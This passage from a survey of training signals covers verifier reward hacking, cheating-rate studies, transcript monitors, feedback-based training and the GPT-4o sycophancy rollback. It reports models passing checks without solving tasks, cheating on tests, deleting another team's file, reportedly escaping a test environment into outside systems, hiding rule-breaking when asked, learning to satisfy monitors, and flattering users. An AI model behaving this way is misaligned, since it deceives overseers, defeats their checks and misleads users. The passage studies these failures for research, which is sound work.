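*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found hacking of this kind in tasks where a model has to work out a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models wrote answers that fit the examples and passed the check but didn't contain a general rule. This behavior appeared in models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, and not in models trained without them, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't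 identify the cause. Much stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which training with a check that used only the given examples produced the shortcut. Training with a check that also applied the model's answer to an altered but logically equivalent task eliminated it. Pasupat and Liang's invented tables exposed programs that were right by accident in much the same way, so testing answers in an altered world works against both problems.

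### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking is hard to measure because a successful hack looks like a correct solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by changing coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. The pass rate therefore directly measures how often a model cheats. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. These results show what models do when honest work can't succeed, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists and may be easier than cheating.

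Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, measures cheating on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The results from December 2026 cover 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
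|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The broad definition includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. That could be carelessness as easily as an attempt to score well. With so few repetitions, the small gaps near the top of the table may not mean much, but chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

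These results complicate the finding that stronger models cheat more, because GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, had the lowest cheating rate. The two tests are too different for one to refute the other, but these results show that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in evaluations of hacking ability, without prompting the models to cheat. It counted any action outside the task's scope or against an explicit rule as cheating. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until its attempts to reach outside services set off a security alert.

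AISI attributes much of the variation to training techniques, not just to ability. It also cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive. Reward hacking doesn't require such an intention, since a policy gradient strengthens whatever behavior was rewarded.

Cheating may also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports on an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. An agent pursuing a high score can do damage beyond the wrong answer that a spurious Geoquery program gives a user. InternetUA also reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site, to find answers to a cybersecurity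 evaluation.

### Testing the check

Finding a weakness in a checker takes the least effort before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, which means running it on many generated inputs and looking for wrong verdicts. Zhong and colleagues used the same technique to find useful databases. Fuzzing can catch ordinary programming errors, such as a checker that runs too few tests, without training a model to discover them. It can't show that no weakness remains, because a model in training may produce outputs unlike the generated inputs.

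Developers therefore also inspect what models do to earn their scores. AISI uses a language model to read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and every action. The US standards agency, NIST, reviews agents' records with a similar tool and had people confirm each successful cheat it reported. Both warn that their tools can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. Simpler methods are not enough. In AISI's tests, asking models whether they had broken the rules didn't always reveal that they had, and reading only their reasoning missed some of the cheating.

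A monitor is less dependable once it becomes part of the reward. If developers penalize every cheat it detects, training also favors the cheats it misses, and the model can learn to satisfy the monitor as it would any other check. DeepSeek limited R1's training on a reward model to 400 steps for a similar reason. Developers can notice when a rising score no longer reflects better work if they keep some checks out of training, such as altered tasks on which the model has never earned a reward.

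## Feedback that says more than right or wrong

When code fails a unit test, the computer can usually report the input, the expected output, what the code produced instead and the line where it crashed. A learner that reduces all of this to −1 loses most of the information. Goldwasser and Roth had to use counts of past successes to guess which part of a failed query was wrong, whereas the message "division by zero" with a line number points almost directly at the fault. A 2010 parser couldn't have used such a message because it couldn't read English. Language models can read it, so developers can train them on the message as well as the pass-or-fail result.

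### Trying again after reading the errors

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, let a model see why its code failed and try again. They trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 competition problems, with this procedure:

1. The model reads a problem and writes a program.
2. Software runs the program on the problem's public tests, of which there are often only one or two. If it fails, the failed tests and any error messages go into the conversation, and the model writes another program.
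3. This ends when a program passes the public tests, or after three attempts.
4. Software runs the last program on a larger set of private tests. The reward is +1 if it passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. Any response without valid code costs 0.2.
5. The PPO algorithm updates the model.

The private tests are necessary because the error messages contain the expected outputs, which a model could otherwise learn to copy into its next program.

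One problem is to find the largest possible remainder when dividing one whole number by another, with both numbers between two given limits. For the limits 8 and 26, the trained model's first program printed 13, and the feedback showed that the answer should be 12. Its second program tried every divisor and ran out of time. Its third used a correct and fast formula.

This method uses the error message only as input to the next attempt. The model learns to use error messages, but the update gives every token in a response the same credit or blame, so the messages don't determine which parts of the failed program to change.

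Gehring and colleagues compared three attempts with feedback against three independent attempts at the same problem. In both cases, only one program counts:

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
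| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the models gained almost nothing from the feedback and often returned the same code again. After training, the smaller model was slightly worse than before at independent attempts, so its entire improvement came from using feedback. That improvement depends on having tests to run while the model is in use.

A model trained on pass or fail alone provides a fairer comparison. When Gehring and colleagues trained the larger model on single attempts and then gave it three attempts with feedback, it solved 32.9% of the problems, about 7 points fewer than the model trained with feedback. They also trained the smaller model on three attempts without showing it any test results, and it solved only 10.9%, compared with 16.0% when it saw them. But the version without test results had to write three programs even if the first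 was right, so it could replace a correct program with a wrong one. The gap therefore probably overstates the value of the feedback messages.

Another experiment kept the rule for stopping but replaced the error messages with messages from unrelated problems. The trained models then repaired fewer programs, so they had been using the content of the messages. However, the chance of at least one success in ten conversations fell only slightly, so the models had also learned to try something different after a failure, regardless of the message.

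### Using the message to assign blame

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that uses the feedback to work out which tokens to change. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger teacher. In SDPO, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher is given the feedback.

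In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then goes over its original answer again with the feedback in its input and recalculates how likely each token is. It doesn't have to write a new answer, so this step is fast. Each possible token gets its own advantage:

A = log [p(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / p(token | question, answer so far)]

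Here is how that works with invented probabilities, treating `+ 1` as a single token:

| Token | Before feedback | After feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, at the start of the line | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| `+ 1`, after `n` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| A closing bracket, after `n` | 0.05 | 0.85 | +2.83 |

GRPO would penalize `return` as much as `+ 1`, while SDPO leaves the probability of `return` unchanged and raises that of the closing bracket, which the model did not write.

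On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27.9% before training. Training it with GRPO on pass-or-fail results raised the score to 41.2%, and training it with SDPO instead raised it to 48.8%. SDPO also reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many answers. The same problems appear to have been used for both training and scoring, though half of the tests were held back during training. The result is therefore good evidence that SDPO learns faster, but weaker evidence of how well it performs on new problems.

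The gain didn't come from error messages alone. When one of the model's attempts passes, SDPO can also show that solution to the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues varied what the teacher read and measured accuracy over the first 60 training steps:

| What the teacher read | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test output, including errors | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
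| Both, and the student's original attempt | 44.5% |

A pass/fail check is enough to identify a correct solution, so the method reached 42.6% without error messages. Adding the messages raised the score by 5.7 points. Using error messages alone gave a score slightly below GRPO's final score. Showing the teacher the original attempt hurt performance because the teacher tended to stick to it.

SDPO also helped on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was right or wrong. It averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, although it did worse on biology. Its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. This fits Samineni and colleagues' objection that giving every token equal credit rewards useless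 steps.

The method requires a model that can make good use of feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) also proves that moving a student toward a teacher with a higher average reward doesn't always raise the student's reward, because objectives like SDPO's don't account for how early tokens affect later choices. It proposes an objective that guarantees improvement under certain assumptions.

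### Learning before the first success

Unlike a right-or-wrong signal, error messages can help a model learn before any attempt succeeds. Two programs may fail for different reasons, and a model can correct one mistake without solving the whole problem.

Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine problems for which the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. They trained the model on one problem at a time, updating it after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the unchanged model. A long conversation, in which the model could read feedback on its earlier attempts, succeeded 35.6% of the time. SDPO took 321 attempts to solve one problem that neither of the other methods solved.

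The teacher usually couldn't solve these problems either, even with the feedback. It could apparently identify mistakes in programs it couldn't write correctly itself, and many small corrections eventually added up to a working program. The experiment covered only nine problems and left out those that none of the three methods could solve. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the idea by having the model write a diagnosis after each failure and save general lessons for the teacher to use on later problems.

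### Consequences without a score

Many environments show what an action did without showing whether it was right. For example, a website may accept a form without indicating whether every field was correct. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train agents on what happens after their actions, without a reward.

They start with expert demonstrations, which are records of the right action in each situation. At each recorded state, the agent also tries several actions of its own, and the environment returns the state that follows each one. The first training method, implicit world modeling, teaches the model to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. It minimizes

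L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

For example, if the agent enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, the model learns to predict the error message. Training then continues on the expert's actions. The same network makes the predictions and chooses the actions, so what it has learned about the site can improve its choices.

In the second method, self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action and its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. For a shopper with a $20 limit, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt is the right color but costs too much, while a $15 blue one meets both requirements. The model then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action.

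These are the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in four of the eight environments:

| Environment | Imitating the expert | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner, planning trips | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| WebArena-Lite, realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

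Both methods improved on imitation in every environment, with all three models tested. The explanations seem to help only when the model has seen what the alternative actions led to. When it explained the expert's actions without that information, its success rate on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain imitation.

These gains are relative to imitation, not to training with rewards. Three of the environments could also provide a reward, and Zhang and colleagues continued training there with GRPO. Models that had learned from consequences before GRPO ended up performing better than models that had only imitated the expert, so learning from consequences and training with rewards complement each other.

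The method still needs human demonstrations to show what the agent should have done, because the page that appears after a click shows only what the click did. On WebShop, though, it did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them.

### Marks and corrections from users

Users can also give feedback on a system's responses. When users of the academic search tool built by Iyer and colleagues marked a result as correct, the query that produced it joined the training set as if an annotator had written it, much as in AGGRESSIVE. The training set also included hand-written queries for the failures. Ten new users, all computer science graduate students, tried the tool in each of three stages, and it was retrained between stages. The share of results that users accepted rose from 25% in the first stage to 53.7% in the second and 63.5% in the third.

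Someone who asks for papers from a 2016 conference and gets papers from every year may not notice the mistake. A correct query can also return an incomplete list because the database lacks some papers. Iyer and colleagues therefore highlighted how the system had interpreted names and dates, showed users a similar question that had the same query if there was one, and offered "incomplete result" as a separate option. In the last stage, users still accepted 6.3% of the wrong queries and rejected 6.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, about 3% of the queries added to the training set as correct were wrong.

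In *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019) let users explain what the system got wrong. Suppose a user asks how many places Brad worked before September 10. The system describes its program in English as a search for Brad's jobs before that date, and the user replies that it should also count the jobs. The user doesn't need to know the answer or the formal language the program is written in.

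The difficulty is that the system must also learn to understand the correction. Labutov and colleagues train one parser that reads only the question x and another that also reads the correction c, and combine their probabilities for a program z:

p(z | x, c) ∝ p₁(z | x) · p₂(z | x, c)

The learner samples programs, discards any that match the rejected one, and keeps the program with the highest combined score. Both parsers then train on it as if it were a gold program. They need 300 real gold programs to get started.

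One comparison isolates the value of the users' written corrections. A version given only the information about which program was wrong, without the user's correction, improved only slightly over a version given neither. Adding the corrections brought a larger gain, which grew as the number of corrected questions increased to 1,700. The corrections came from crowd workers who imagined being in a conversation, so real users might write less helpful ones.

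### Feedback while the agent acts

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, collected reactions during a game in which a person and an agent gather matching cards in a 3D world. The person types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while watching the agent carry them out.

Each press has to be matched to an action. The learner adds up the presses between one action and the next, allowing 0.2 seconds for human reaction time, and uses the sign of the total as the reward. This covers 63.1% of actions. People often wait to see where the agent is going before they react, so an action without a reward can take one from a later action, up to eight steps ahead. That raises the coverage to 82.2%, with errors in about 7% of the rewards. The update is

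w ← w + η · r · min(1, p_now/p_then) · ∇ log p_now

where r is the reward, p_now is the action's current probability and p_then is its probability when the agent took it. If the agent has already learned to avoid a bad action, the ratio is small, so an old −1 has little further effect.

Over 11 rounds, with 46,573 instructions and a cost of about $16,000, the agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain came from people learning to give better instructions. Suhr and Artzi later brought back the original agent and randomly assigned players to it or the final agent. The original scored 70.4% and the final one 83.6%, so the agent itself had improved by about 13 points.

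In a separate experiment, feedback was about as useful as the same number of games demonstrated by people. After four rounds, an agent that learned from both positive and negative presses scored 81.0%, compared with 76.8% for one that learned only from positive presses. Learning from users can save annotation, but the users have to put up with early mistakes. An agent that started with a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, although players rated only 2% of their first games with it positively.

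### Facts and approval

A failed test and a thumbs-down can both enter training as −1, even though the test checks what a program did and the thumbs-down records a person's opinion of an answer. That opinion may also reflect the answer's tone or whether it agreed with the person.

User reactions fall at different points between the two. A correction to the question about Brad is close to a fact, because the user knows what they meant. A player in the card game can see whether the agent picked up the right card and shares the agent's score, so the player has little reason to reward a mistake. A search user may misjudge a list of papers, but is at least trying to judge whether it is correct. Someone who rates a chatbot's advice may have no way to check it and may only be reporting whether they liked it.

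Random mistakes in ratings do limited damage. In the last stage of the search experiment, users accepted 93.9% of correct queries and 6.3% of wrong ones, so a learner rewarded by their marks would still strongly favor correct queries. A consistent bias is worse. If users approved of 70% of correct answers that contradict them and 80% of wrong answers that agree with them, training would favor agreement, which is a form of reward hacking. Collecting more ratings would strengthen this effect.

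Tests can also mislead, but a developer can add cases to a weak test without asking anyone's opinion. Approval is the right measure when the goal is to please someone, such as when choosing a writing style.

### Training on acceptance and ratings

Companies can collect users' approval on a scale that researchers can't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training a model that suggests edits in a code editor. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company, Cursor, uses the acceptances and rejections for reinforcement learning. According to Plushcap's summary, *Online RL for Cursor Tab*, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

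If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as many useful suggestions as before with fewer interruptions. That is a benefit, but the result also shows that a model can raise its acceptance rate without writing better code, by making no suggestion when its confidence is low.

Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of quality. A programmer may accept code with an unnoticed bug or ignore a good suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes another project's version of the method, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user is still thinking. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that the company can turn user reactions into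 a new version of Composer in about five hours, if that version passes its quality checks.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how approval can go wrong. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

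The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI also names changes to the model's memory and fresher data, and calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that separates the effects. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

The tests before launch had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, but a test based on approval can't reliably detect a model that has learned to win approval at the expense of good advice. Suhr and Artzi had avoided this problem by paying people to judge whether the agent had followed each instruction, separately from the button presses that trained it.

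Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It finished the release on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. It has since committed to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavior concerns even when user ratings are good.

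## Signals that already exist in data

Roth argues more broadly that learners can use signals that exist before anyone builds the system. In their slides for the conference tutorial *Indirectly Supervised Natural Language Processing*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) give the example of a news story about travelers heading to Chicago. One of them "was at O'Hare on Sunday to meet his wife", so a reader can infer that O'Hare is in Chicago, although nobody wrote the story to teach that fact.

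Roth thinks developers will never have enough annotated data for every task. For some tasks, annotation is impossible as well as expensive, because nobody can say exactly what the intermediate representation should look like. He describes three sources of supervision that could replace annotation: cues in existing data, consistency between simpler models, and the environment's response to what a model does.

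### Names that make the news together

Suppose a system has to work out how Russian newspapers spell "Hussein". It would usually be trained on a long list of English names with their Russian spellings, but many language pairs have no such list. *Weakly Supervised Named Entity Transliteration and Discovery from Multilingual Comparable Corpora* (Klementiev and Roth, 2006) uses a news archive instead. Mentions of Hussein peak around the start of the Iraq war in both languages, so the curves of how often the name appears over time have similar shapes.

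Timing alone isn't enough, because "Iraq" has much the same curve as "Hussein". Sound alone isn't enough either, because a model that has seen only a few pairs of names is bad at recognizing others. But the two signals lead to different mistakes. The Russian word for Iraq sounds nothing like "Hussein", and a word that happens to sound like "Hussein" probably won't peak in the same weeks. Klementiev and Roth combine the signals like this:

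1. Train a simple model on 20 known pairs of names, with random pairs of other words as negative examples. The model learns which groups of letters go together, such as "ow" in "Powell" and "au" in "Pauel".
2. For each English name, list the 30 Russian words that the model scores highest.
3. Choose the word on the list whose curve best matches the English one, and keep the pair if the match is close enough.
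4. Retrain the model on the pairs it kept, and repeat.

For "Forsyth", the correct Russian spelling was 24th on the first list, but it had the best curve and became a training example. By the eighth round, the model ranked it first. The procedure is a lot like AGGRESSIVE, but it uses the curve in place of the database's answer.

A language expert supplied the correct spellings for 727 names. Matching by sound alone found about 38% of them, by timing alone 41%, and by both 63%. The archive made the task easier than it would usually be, because the Russian articles were loose translations of the English ones and covered the same stories at nearly the same time. When Klementiev and Roth randomly moved articles to nearby days, the accuracy of timing alone fell from 41% to 12%. Counting mentions over longer periods raised it to 28%.

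The method also needed some ordinary supervision. Software had already found the names in the English text, and people removed its mistakes. With 5 known pairs instead of 20, the model never improved.

### Category names and hyperlinks

A person can sort articles into "hockey" and "baseball" without seeing labeled examples, because the category names have meanings. Dataless classification does the same thing by computer. It turns the document d and each category name lᵢ into lists of numbers, and picks the category closest to the document:

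l* = argmin over i of distance(Φ(lᵢ), Φ(d))

Φ is the function that produces the numbers. In the version that Roth found most successful for sorting by topic, each number measures how strongly a word is associated with one Wikipedia article. Here is an example with invented numbers and only three articles:

| Text | "Ice hockey" | "Goalkeeper" | "Home run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document: "The goalie stopped 30 shots" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
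| Category: hockey | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Category: baseball | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

One common distance for lists like these is 1 minus the sum of the products. For hockey that is 1 − (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.04, and for baseball it is 1 − 0.224 ≈ 0.78, so the document goes under hockey. This works even for a single document, whereas methods that group similar documents need a whole collection. Wikipedia also links its English article "Basketball" to the Italian "Pallacanestro", so Italian text can be sorted into the same English categories.

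The weakness is that the category name must describe what belongs in the category. An insurer's "type B claim", for example, has no Wikipedia article, and Yin and colleagues list sorting into an organization's own categories among the tasks that still need supervision.

Links within Wikipedia provide a more direct signal. "Clinton" could mean Bill Clinton, Hillary Clinton or the Clinton Nuclear Generating Station, among others. When an editor links the word to the right article, the link and the surrounding text become a training example for a model that must make the same choice elsewhere. The editor adds the link to help readers, but is doing much the same work as an annotator. Most medical databases don't have such links, so Roth and a colleague instead used the small share of concepts that appear in several databases. These were enough to train a good model.

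A cue that correlates with the right answer can also mislead. *The Lean Data Scientist* (Shani, Zarecki and Shahaf, 2022), a survey of ways to reduce labeling, describes research that seemed to identify people's gender from the texture of the iris. Most papers reported over 80% accuracy, and one reported 99.5%. Most of the models later turned out to be detecting mascara. Shani and colleagues cite this as evidence that incidental cues can be powerful, but it is at least as much a warning about relying on them. A model that relies on mascara will fail on women who don't wear it, and its developers won't notice if their test photos have the same bias. A second, unrelated cue offers some protection, as sound did for the Russian names.

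### Simple models that have to agree

Sometimes labels exist for the parts of a task but not for the whole. A sentence expresses relations through its verbs, prepositions and compound nouns, among other things. Annotators have labeled separate collections of text for many of these, but no large collection has all the labels. Roth proposes training a model on each collection and then requiring the models' outputs to be consistent with each other.

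The order of events is a simpler example. Suppose separate predictions about a news story give these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The arrest came before the trial | 0.9 |
| The trial came before the sentence | 0.8 |
| The arrest came before the sentence | 0.4 |

Taking the more likely option each time gives an impossible order, because the sentence would come before the arrest but after the trial. The system therefore looks for the most probable combination that forms a consistent order. Arrest, trial, sentence scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, and the next best order, with the sentence first, scores 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108. Choosing the first order corrects the third prediction. The system can then use the corrected prediction to train the model that made the mistake, even though nobody has labeled this story.

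Someone still has to write the rules, but one rule covers every story. However, the rules guarantee only that the predictions are consistent. If the first two predictions had been wrong but had high confidence scores, the same rule could have overturned a correct third one.

### Distant supervision and pretraining

Roth distinguishes incidental supervision from distant supervision, in which a heuristic labels a complete training set for ordinary supervised training. Shani and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2009 that used Freebase. If Freebase listed two people as married, any sentence that mentioned both became an example of how English expresses marriage. This produces a lot of data without manual labeling, but it also labels sentences like "Barack and Michelle Obama visited a school" as expressing marriage.

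In the search for Russian names, by contrast, no complete training set exists, and the learner has to combine several weak signals. That distinction fits Roth's other examples less well. Wikipedia's links, for instance, amount to a ready-made training set, so learning from them looks much like distant supervision with better labels.

Pretraining on text is closer still to Roth's idea, and he traces it to work on spelling from the 1990s. To learn when to write "accept" and when "except", a program can hide these words in edited text and try to recover them, using the writer's choice as the label. Language models are trained the same way, but on every word. Roth notes that word vectors rest on the same assumption. The spelling programs had a more precise set of wrong answers, such as "except" where the writer had put "accept", so they could correct text without further training.

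### Labels after large language models

Language models are strong evidence for Roth's thesis, since most of what they learn comes from text that nobody annotated for the purpose. But Roth and his colleagues qualified this in a 2023 tutorial. In its written summary, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept that models such as BERT, which reads text but doesn't write it, may need no supervision beyond the text itself, but they say that models that write text use "vast amounts of supervision and reinforcement learning signals". According to the tutorial slides, this data, which includes human feedback, costs more than earlier kinds of supervision.

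This was a fair description in 2023, though it included no cost figures. Developers have since replaced some of the human work, as DeepSeek did for R1. The tutorial's claim that language models can't efficiently connect information from several documents is also out of date, since current models can read many documents at once.

Yin and colleagues point out that people rarely mention facts that everyone knows, so a model may see few statements about how long ordinary activities take. They propose searching for sentences that fit a pattern, such as "I played basketball for 2 hours", and training on the durations. Someone has to think of the pattern, but it then works on any amount of text.

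### Rewards from ordinary text

Reinforcement learning can also get its answers from existing text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason before it predicts the next token of a document. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, the text so far is "Electric force grows with charge" and the next word is "size". Every position in a document provides an answer to check against, but that answer is only the word the writer chose, so a model that predicts "and" here gets 0 even though "and" is also a good continuation.

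They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps and tested it on tokens that were hard to predict:

| Method | Easier tokens | Medium | Hardest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction, before training | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Reasoning first, before training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Reasoning first, after training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The last two rows show a large improvement, mostly because the model started out so bad at the unfamiliar task. The improvement over ordinary prediction is 3 to 4 points, and the model could write thousands of tokens of reasoning to predict a single token. Training helped a little on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

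Also, the training text was 4,428 competition math problems with their solutions, not the ordinary web text the idea suggests, and the model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. Dong and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid them by starting from base models and using web pages and textbooks as well as reasoning data. They also reward the reasoning by how much it helps:

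r = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is about −0.69. The model therefore gets some credit for reasoning that helps, even if the prediction remains uncertain.

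These are average scores on math and science benchmarks, before and after the usual later training on example solutions and verifiable rewards:

| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| The same, with more ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| The same, with RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron, 12 billion parameters | 42.8 | 65.3 |
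| The same, with RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

For Nemotron, RLP's lead shrinks from 18.5 points to 2.8 after later training. The model could also have learned most of what RLP taught it from that later training, so the benefit to a finished model is much smaller than 18.5 points. The remaining gains are still useful, and extra compute doesn't explain them. In a separate comparison, ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much text to match the compute RLP spent on reasoning, and it still scored 38.0 against RLP's 43.4.

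Writing reasoning during training still takes a lot of compute for a whole pretraining corpus. *REER-PT* (2026) proposes writing short explanations in advance, guided by how well they help predict the text, and then training on the expanded text in the ordinary way.

### Rewards from agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, do without stored answers altogether. Their model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common one serves as the correct answer. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. They train directly on the test questions, but without the real answers:

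| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, so its results are weak evidence of the value of voting. Llama's 15-point improvement on the same test is better evidence.

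Voting can work even when a model is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are spread across many different answers. If 20% of the answers are right and no single wrong answer reaches 10%, the right answer will usually win. At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got about 13% of the AIME problems right in single attempts, while voting picked the right answer on 37%.

Zuo and colleagues also point out that 92% of the rewards were correct at that stage, because most wrong answers still correctly get a 0 when the vote picks a wrong answer. They call this a "lucky hit", but it is a weak explanation for the improvement. If 13% of the answers are right, giving 0 to everything would be correct 87% of the time and teach the model nothing. What the model learns depends on which answers get a 1, and after a wrong vote all of those answers are wrong.

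More samples can't fix a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show this for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability ρ and writes m answers, the chance that the vote differs from the answer the model favors is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. If ρ is 0.6, the vote is wrong about 21% of the time with 15 answers and about 5% with 65. But if ρ is 0.4, the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the vote is wrong 79% of the time with 15 answers and 95% with 65. The system generally can't detect this problem without outside help, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

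Repeated training on majority votes makes the majority larger. He, Zuo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TTRL, studied this effect in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). They trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 math problems, basing rewards on majority votes in one experiment and correct answers in another. Voting worked as well at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers, and adjusted the settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

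They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding its confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Small datasets are safer because they change the model less, which may be why TTRL worked on short tests. Training on one problem may also help with another, even if the rewarded answers are wrong. But the evidence is one experiment that tested only two other problems, and the model had already learned to solve both when trained on them directly.

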